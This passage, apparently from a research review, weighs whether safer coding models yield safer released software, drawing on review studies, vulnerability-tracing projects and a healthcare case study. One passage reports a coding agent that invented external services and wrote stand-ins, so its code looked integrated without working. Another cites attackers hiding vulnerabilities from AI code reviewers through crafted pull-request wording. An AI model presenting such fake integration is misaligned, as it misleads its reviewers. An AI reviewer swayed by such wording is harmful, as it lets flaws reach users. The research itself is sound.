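| Invented case | Changes per day | Minutes per change | κ | c | w | Vulnerable changes released in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 24 | 20 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 30 |
| Safer model, twice as many changes | 10 | 12 | 20 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 55 |
| The flaws also take longer to find | 10 | 12 | 30 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 67 |

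In the second case, the reviewer still receives one vulnerable change a day but has half as long to look at each change. The number of vulnerable changes released nearly doubles, even though the model is twice as safe. In the third case, restoring the catch rate to 0.70 would take six hours of review a day instead of two. A sensible reviewer would do better than the formula predicts by spending more time on a login page than on a change of font.

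Some evidence suggests that the volume of code has risen. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites a study of 806 open-source projects in which lines added rose by 281% in the first month after the projects adopted Cursor's agent, though the gain faded after two months. It also cites telemetry from more than 10,000 developers, in which review time per pull request rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. If this is time reviewers spent examining the changes, the table's assumption that reviews were simply rushed is wrong for those teams. If it includes time that pull requests spent waiting for a reviewer, the increase may instead mean that reviewers couldn't keep up.

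Plausible code raises κ because it lacks the usual warning signs, such as clumsy names and inconsistent style, that can lead a reviewer to look more closely. Models usually write tidy code. In Tang and colleagues' study, 11 of the 28 participants praised the style and readability of code that the researchers had chosen for its bugs.

Reviewers of AI-written changes may also have nobody to ask why a check is missing, whereas a human author could say whether they had a reason for leaving it out. Among Rahman and colleagues' 158 respondents who found AI-written changes harder to approve, 47 mentioned unclear intent or doubted that the person submitting the code understood it. When the intent is unclear, the reviewer has to work out what the code should do before judging whether it does so safely.

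Even the evidence that comes with a change may need checking. In one case that Baltes and colleagues quote, an agent invented external services and wrote stand-ins for them, so its code fitted together but didn't connect to any real service. An agent that forgets to limit login attempts will probably not write a test for that limit either, so someone has to think of the attack independently to find the problem.

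This suggests that models could be improved in a way that security benchmarks don't measure. If a model made smaller changes, stated its assumptions and listed the security behaviour it had not tested, reviewers might find flaws faster even if w stayed the same. This needs testing with real reviewers, because the redesigned display in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* barely improved people's accuracy.

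### Models as reviewers

Better models could also raise the catch rate by doing some of the reviewing. In the projects Zhong and colleagues studied, agents started 55.7% of the review conversations, but the researchers had chosen projects that often used AI reviewers. Developers adopted 16.6% of the agents' code suggestions, compared with 56.5% of those from human reviewers. Between 85% and 87% of the conversations agents started ended after the first comment.

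Developers may have ignored good suggestions, so a low adoption rate does not prove that the suggestions were bad. Zhong and colleagues relied partly on a language model to judge whether a later change addressed a comment, but the model agreed with a person in all 50 cases they checked. Code size and complexity grew more after developers adopted an agent's suggestion than after they adopted a person's, which could make the next review harder.

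Shen and colleagues measured how often three Claude models were right when reviewing 90 agent-written changes to Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed a standard benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong according to stronger tests and a further check of every label. The three researchers took part in that check. Each model reviewed each change at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering.

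| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted, low effort | Wrong changes accepted, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Across all models and settings, the reviewers rejected wrong changes in 205 of 495 reviews (41%) and correct ones in 27 of 315 (9%). These wrong changes were unusually hard to catch, since they had already passed one set of tests. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, it is also debatable whether the original request required what the stronger tests checked. Without those 32, the benefit of high effort is no longer statistically supported. Shen and colleagues conclude that no setting is a strong safeguard, even though they develop a tool that uses AI review.

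The experiment did not test security. The instructions told the models to reject a change only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered, and to treat security remarks as feedback. A team that used the same instructions could merge a vulnerable change even though its AI reviewer had detected the flaw.

False alarms make up a larger share of a reviewer's rejections as the code improves. Shen and colleagues found that about one in six Django changes that pass the ordinary tests fail the stronger ones. At that rate, 167 out of 1,000 changes would be wrong, and Opus at high effort would reject about 92 of them. At the average false alarm rate of 9%, it would also reject about 71 correct changes, so 44% of its rejections would be mistaken. If a better coding model made only 50 wrong changes in 1,000, about three quarters of the rejections would be mistaken. Developers might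 then start to ignore the reviewer, as they do with scanners that raise too many false alarms.

Cost is a smaller obstacle, since the Opus reviews averaged about nine cents each. A team could afford several reviews of every change, but repeated reviews help less if they all miss the same flaws. In 94% of the conversations in Zhong and colleagues' data where an agent reviewed AI-generated code, the same agent had written the code. Self-review can still be worthwhile. The models in Sun and colleagues' study found most of the flaws in their own code when asked, though the study did not measure false alarms.

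Finding a problem also doesn't guarantee a good repair. *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), by the AI company Imbue, describes a system in which one agent wrote code, a second reviewed it and a third acted on the comments. The reviewer raised legitimate issues, but adding the review and revision steps did not significantly change the average score on a benchmark of programming tasks.

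Giving an AI reviewer the results of static analysis creates a risk of overtrust. In Liu and Gao's experiments, even accurate notes from an analyser barely improved the models' accuracy. In an early test on 30 pairs of functions, each with one vulnerable and one repaired function, a model judged both correctly in ten pairs. When the researchers presented the analyser's facts as a checklist, the model got only five or six pairs right, because it called more functions safe after working through the list.

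The models disputed false alarms far more often than false assurances that a safety check was present. Attackers could exploit this kind of weakness. Liu and Gao cite work by Alexopoulos and colleagues, who hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from AI review systems by carefully wording the information attached to a pull request.

Liu and Gao told the models to treat an analyser's assurances as unproven claims, which helped in their first tests but not when they repeated the test on new code. A more promising method was to have the model check each note against the code in a separate step, then show it which notes had turned out to be false. When the assurances were false, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 percentage points, but a second model's gain was about half as large and not statistically significant.

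## Security records of released code

Once a project publishes its code, outsiders can look for flaws in it and use the project's history to see which commit last changed each line. Researchers combine these histories with public vulnerability reports to study AI-written code that has passed whatever checks its developers made. Most of the evidence comes from open-source projects, and some of that code may never run on a server attackers can reach.

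### How researchers identify AI-written code

The most reliable sign that an AI tool helped write a commit is a label the tool adds itself. Claude Code, for example, adds a line to the commit message naming the model as co-author. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) searched for such lines and for the account names and email addresses of AI tools, and found 302,600 labelled commits in 6,299 repositories.

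A labelled commit almost certainly involved AI, but many unlabelled ones did too. Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, and some developers delete the labels. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026) examined 181,555 commits from a university course and found no labels from coding agents, although some students credited AI in their project descriptions.

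Missing labels also distort the comparison with human code, because unlabelled AI-written commits are counted as human. Suppose 4% of AI-written commits and 2% of human-written ones contain a vulnerability. If AI wrote half of the unlabelled commits, 3% of the unlabelled commits would be vulnerable, and the measured gap would be one percentage point instead of two.

Some studies also accept a developer's remark, such as "generated with ChatGPT", which *LLMVul* (2026) treats as slightly less certain than a tool's label. Others look for an agent's configuration file, which shows that a project has prepared to use an agent but not which commits the agent wrote.

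Classifiers estimate from the code itself whether AI wrote it, so they can cover commits without labels. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, built one by combining several existing detectors. On a test set that was half human and half AI code, it was correct about 72% of the time. The published scores imply that it labelled about 29% of the human files as AI-written. If only one file in ten were AI-written, about four in five of the files it labelled as AI would be human-written.

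The test may also have been too easy. All of its human code dated from 2008 to 2010, so a classifier could do well partly by telling old code from new. When Wang and colleagues applied their classifier to real projects, they put AI's contribution at 60% to 68% throughout 2022. Humans probably wrote much of the code attributed to AI, since ChatGPT came out only in November of that year.

### What the repository studies found

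Wang and colleagues applied the classifier to commits from GitHub's 1,000 most popular repositories between 2022 and mid-2025. It labelled 38.6% of documentation files as AI-written, 34.5% of files with core program logic, 22.3% of tests and 9.7% of configuration and data files. The paper's abstract describes a different pattern, in which AI writes many of the tests and people write most of the core logic. The share labelled AI-written ranged from 25.4% for Java to 45.4% for TypeScript. The classifier's false alarms alone could account for the figures for Java and C (27.3%).

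The researchers also examined more than 7,000 code changes linked to entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Two types of weakness stood out for how often the classifier attributed them to AI: CWE-1236 (50.7% of cases) and CWE-916 (43.1%). CWE-1236 is text in an exported spreadsheet that runs as a formula when someone opens the file. CWE-916 is a password hash that an attacker can compute too quickly. The CWE-916 result fits the password experiments, where assistants often suggested a fast hash.

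AI-labelled vulnerabilities were about as severe as human-labelled ones, but attackers could exploit a larger share of them over a network (86.8% versus 80.8%). This may only be because AI writes more web code.

These results do not show that AI-written code is less secure overall. Code labelled as human-written accounted for more than 75% of the vulnerabilities, and the classifier gave that label to between 55% and 75% of files, depending on the language. At face value, these figures suggest that the AI code was safer, but they come from different sets of code, and a vulnerability published in 2024 may be in code that long predates AI assistants. The paper is also inconsistent about whether AI introduces more vulnerabilities than it repairs, since its comparison by language shows more introduced and its timeline mostly shows more repaired.

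The abstract also claims that flaws introduced by AI last longer when review is shallow. The paper doesn't report how long these flaws lasted or how carefully anyone reviewed the code, so the claim remains a hypothesis.

Liu and colleagues come closer to measuring how long flaws last. They ran static analysis before and after each AI-written commit, then checked whether each new issue was still in the latest version of the project. They found that 22.7% of the issues they tracked were still there. However, 89.3% of all the issues were code smells, meaning untidy code that is harder to maintain, so the figure may not hold for vulnerabilities. The figure also doesn't show how long issues last, because newer issues have had less time to disappear. In one security example, Copilot wrote a call that could let an attacker run system commands, and a later commit, also made with Copilot's help, removed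 the risky setting.

Two earlier studies are often cited for the share of AI-written code that has weaknesses. *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (Fu, Liang and colleagues, 2023) found weaknesses in 29.5% of Python snippets and 24.2% of JavaScript snippets. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) found them in 12.1% of the files it analysed. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) gives the 12.1% as a figure for Python, but it covers every language in Schreiber and Tippe's study.

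| Study | AI-written code examined | Main result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | 733 snippets | Weaknesses in 29.5% (Python) and 24.2% (JavaScript) | Other AI tools and languages |
| Schreiber and Tippe | 7,703 files | Weaknesses in 12.1% of analysed files | Other AI tools and languages |
| Wang and colleagues | Files and CVE-linked changes that a classifier labelled AI | Some weakness types overrepresented | Code that the classifier labelled human |
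| Liu and colleagues | 302,600 labelled commits | 22.7% of tracked issues remained | The same files before each commit |

The first two rows are not evidence that AI code became safer between 2023 and 2025, because one study counted snippets and the other whole files, and they covered different mixtures of tools. ChatGPT accounted for 817 of the 861 files in which Schreiber and Tippe found a weakness, while the earlier study covered Copilot, CodeWhisperer and Codeium. Neither study had a human comparison group, so they can't show whether developers would have written safer code without AI.

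### Vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

The Vibe Security Radar, a project at Georgia Tech, takes published vulnerabilities and finds the commit that fixed each one. It then uses `git blame`, a command that shows which commit last changed a line, to look for the commit that introduced the flaw. If that commit has an AI tool's label, a language model checks whether the change caused the vulnerability.

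In its newest figures, which cover 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* had scanned 46,831 advisories, which are public notices about vulnerabilities, and linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI tools. It rated 43 of the 78 high or critical. Only 24% of the advisories came with a fix to trace, so the 78 are about 0.7% of the roughly 11,200 that the project could investigate. That percentage is a poor measure of how risky AI code is, because many of the other vulnerabilities must predate AI tools or involve unlabeled AI code.

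Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, told Infosecurity Magazine that the true number is probably five to ten times higher. Zhao gave the example of OpenClaw, an open-source project that relies heavily on vibe coding. It has more than 300 advisories, but its developers removed most of the AI labels, and Zhao's team could confirm only about 20 cases. Even so, OpenClaw accounts for five of the ten most recent vulnerabilities on Zhao's project page, so one project's practices can noticeably change the total.

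Claude Code and Copilot account for most of the cases, but Zhao explains in Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* that this is partly because they leave the clearest signatures.

Tracing a flaw back to its origin can also go wrong. Leith (2026) notes in *Between the Commits* that *git blame* may point to a commit that only reformatted a line. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) cites research in which even tools designed for vulnerabilities struggled to find the commit responsible. Missing protections are probably the hardest case. If a fix only adds a hostname check, there is no faulty line to trace, and someone has to decide which earlier commit should have included the check.

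### Why the count is rising

The project found about 18 cases in the last seven months of its 2025 coverage, then six in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March. This rise could mean that AI tools are writing worse code, but there are at least three other explanations. Each of the middle four rows in this table of invented numbers changes one factor, which doubles the count.

| Invented case | AI-written changes released | Vulnerable | Found and published | Traceable to AI | Count |
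|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 2% | 5% | 50% | 5 |
| More code | 20,000 | 2% | 5% | 50% | 10 |
| More searching for flaws | 10,000 | 2% | 10% | 50% | 10 |
| Better labels | 10,000 | 2% | 5% | 100% | 10 |
| Worse code | 10,000 | 4% | 5% | 50% | 10 |
| Safer code, but more of everything else | 40,000 | 1% | 10% | 100% | 40 |

In the last row, the code is twice as safe and the count is eight times as high.

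There is good evidence that the amount of AI code and the search for flaws have both grown. Zhao told Infosecurity Magazine that Claude Code alone wrote over 4% of public GitHub commits in the month before the interview, and expects that "more AI code means more AI-introduced vulnerabilities". *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that monthly CVE disclosures of all kinds doubled in 2026. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) attributes rising CVE numbers partly to AI-assisted bug hunting, but also to organisations clearing backlogs and to people examining open-source projects that nobody had studied closely before.

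AI-linked repairs also increased. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) counted 36 advisories from 2025 whose fixes showed signs of AI involvement, and 431 from the first nine months of 2026. Greater use of AI and more consistent labels would raise the counts of both AI-linked repairs and AI-linked vulnerabilities.

The project's count therefore shows that AI tools have introduced serious vulnerabilities into published software, and that these got past any review they received. It can't show whether a typical AI-written change became more or less dangerous, because it doesn't include AI-written changes with no known vulnerability.

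### A healthcare platform without line-by-line review

Repository records rarely show which checks a change went through. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes those checks in detail for one platform. An operator with no formal software training used coding agents to build it for a healthcare practice, where it handles scheduling and payroll and helps with note-taking. She could not have reviewed the code line by line, so she relied on other controls.

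The operator approved or revised the agent's plan before the agent wrote anything. The finished change had to pass the project's tests and a review by a second agent, which had not seen the first agent's conversation. She then tried the change on a private copy of the platform and decided whether to release it. The agents had no access to the real data. When she confirmed a failure, she had an agent look for similar problems elsewhere and, where appropriate, add a test. She also recreated failures to check whether the tests caught them.

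Trying out a page worked well for features she could see, but she had to depend on automated reports for the rest, and several were misleading. Some monitors confirmed that backup steps had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running, and nothing reported the failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result, so if 80 of 100 checks returned a result and 76 passed, it would show 95% instead of 76%. In the most serious incident, a monitor misclassified a long job as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform.

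Ferris and Bonilla compared the platform's checks with four public sets of security requirements and found that the checks covered 69 of 84 items (82.1%). This figure measures which topics the checks addressed, not how many vulnerabilities they would catch. The agents that reviewed the code came from the same model family as the agent that wrote it, so they may have shared its blind spots.

One case can show that somebody without training can run a real platform this way and that particular checks can fail silently, but not how often they fail or whether the platform is safer than one that professionals reviewed by hand. The study drew on project records and two interviews with the operator, who had helped create both the system and its controls and may have judged them generously. It has no count of vulnerabilities caught and missed, so it gives no catch rate.

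### Does any dataset follow model versions?

To determine from security records alone whether safer code models lead to safer deployed software, researchers would need data linking each model version to the number of vulnerabilities per released change over time. None of the studies found on this topic has published such data.

Hua's study comes closest to measuring how a change of model affects released code. It identified the model from a line in the pull request description, which matched the commits 96% to 99% of the time in a check of 200 pull requests. Besides the suspension of Claude Fable 5, the study covers five ordinary upgrades, with 1,208 developers and 15,442 pull requests. After an upgrade, the share of pull requests with a failed automated check changed by +0.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +2.0). These checks include builds and ordinary tests, so a model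 could write much safer code without changing the failure rate.

The Georgia Tech project has data on real vulnerabilities, but it groups them by tool rather than model version and does not include the total number of changes. SWE-chat's published security analysis compares ways of working, not models.

Several studies compare model versions on set tasks. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) tracks the gap between working code and secure code across versions. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) found that some scanner findings were less common in patches from a later Claude model but more common in those from a later DeepSeek model. Patch size may explain part of the difference, since the later Claude model also wrote smaller patches and the later DeepSeek model wrote larger ones.

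Such results may not hold after pre-release checks. Surikov ran 26 short Python tasks through four Claude models, then had each model repair its code using scanner results and advice from a second model. The models' first drafts averaged 0.82 to 2.03 scanner findings per task. After the repairs, the averages were 0.48 to 0.64, and the model with the cleanest first drafts no longer had the lowest average. A team that repairs its code this way might gain little from a safer model.

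Commit records leave out mistakes that a coding agent fixed before committing. Leith studied a 21,000-line program written entirely by Claude and found that 14.3% of the code-writing steps contained an error that the program's own tests caught first. Those errors appear in the session logs but not in the commit history.

### What could distort a comparison of models

Even a complete dataset could mislead if researchers simply compared commits from an older and a newer model:

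- **Task choice.** Developers may give a new model harder or riskier work. In Hua's data, the share of pull requests that developers opened in their own repositories rose from 64.3% to 74.5% after they switched models, so the work changed along with the model.
- **User skill.** People who adopt a new model early may know more about security, or may be more willing to take risks.
- **Volume.** A team may release more changes with a better model, so its total number of vulnerabilities can rise even if the rate per change falls.
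- **Detection effort.** Code from an older model has been public for longer, so people have had more time to find its flaws. A new model can look safer simply because nobody has examined its code yet. Better tools for finding flaws have the opposite effect, since they expose more of the flaws in recent code than earlier tools did at the same age.

### Upgrading teams at different times

A company could handle most of these problems by giving its teams a new model on different dates, chosen at random. Suppose 40 teams start on the older model and another ten upgrade every two months. Researchers would compare each team before and after its upgrade, and use the teams still waiting to measure what else changed. If the share of vulnerable changes fell from 4% to 3% in the waiting teams, perhaps because the company introduced a new scanner, and from 4% to 2% in the upgraded teams, the estimated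 benefit of the model would be one percentage point.

In its simplest form, the analysis would be:

**share of released changes that are vulnerable = team + month + β × new model**

The team term accounts for lasting differences between teams in skill and type of software, and the month term accounts for anything that affects every team at once. "New model" is 1 after a team upgrades and 0 before, so β is the average effect of the upgrade. If the benefit grows as teams get used to the model, researchers should compare upgraded teams only with teams that have not yet upgraded, because a team that upgraded earlier is no longer a fair baseline.

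In this design, the researchers would examine all of a team's released code changes, whoever wrote them, because the question is what happens to the team's software when the model improves. They wouldn't need to identify which lines AI wrote, so missing labels and unreliable classifiers wouldn't be a problem. The results would also reflect shifts in what the team chooses to build, which are part of the effect of an upgrade. To separate those shifts from the model's effect on similar work, the researchers could compare code changes of the same type.

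Researchers comparing teams that use different code models would have to look for vulnerabilities themselves instead of waiting for public reports. Auditors could take a random sample of each team's released changes and spend the same amount of time on each change, using the same attacks and without knowing which model the team had. The researchers should report both the share of changes with vulnerabilities and the total number of vulnerabilities per team, because a team that releases more code could have more vulnerabilities even if a smaller share of its changes are affected. If the tools also saved the model's original code, the auditors could measure what share of the model's vulnerabilities were caught before release.

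The main obstacle is sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1% in the share of released changes with security flaws, auditors would need to examine about 2,300 changes under each model, and more if changes from the same team tend to share flaws. About 200 under each model would be enough if they examined only security-sensitive work, such as logins and file uploads, and the share with flaws there fell from 20% to 10%. They should select this work from the task descriptions, because a better model might change which finished code looks risky.

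Developers on the waiting teams might still use the new model through a personal account, and the supplier might change the agent software during the trial. The new model might also copy insecure code written before the upgrade, so a short trial might miss part of the benefit.
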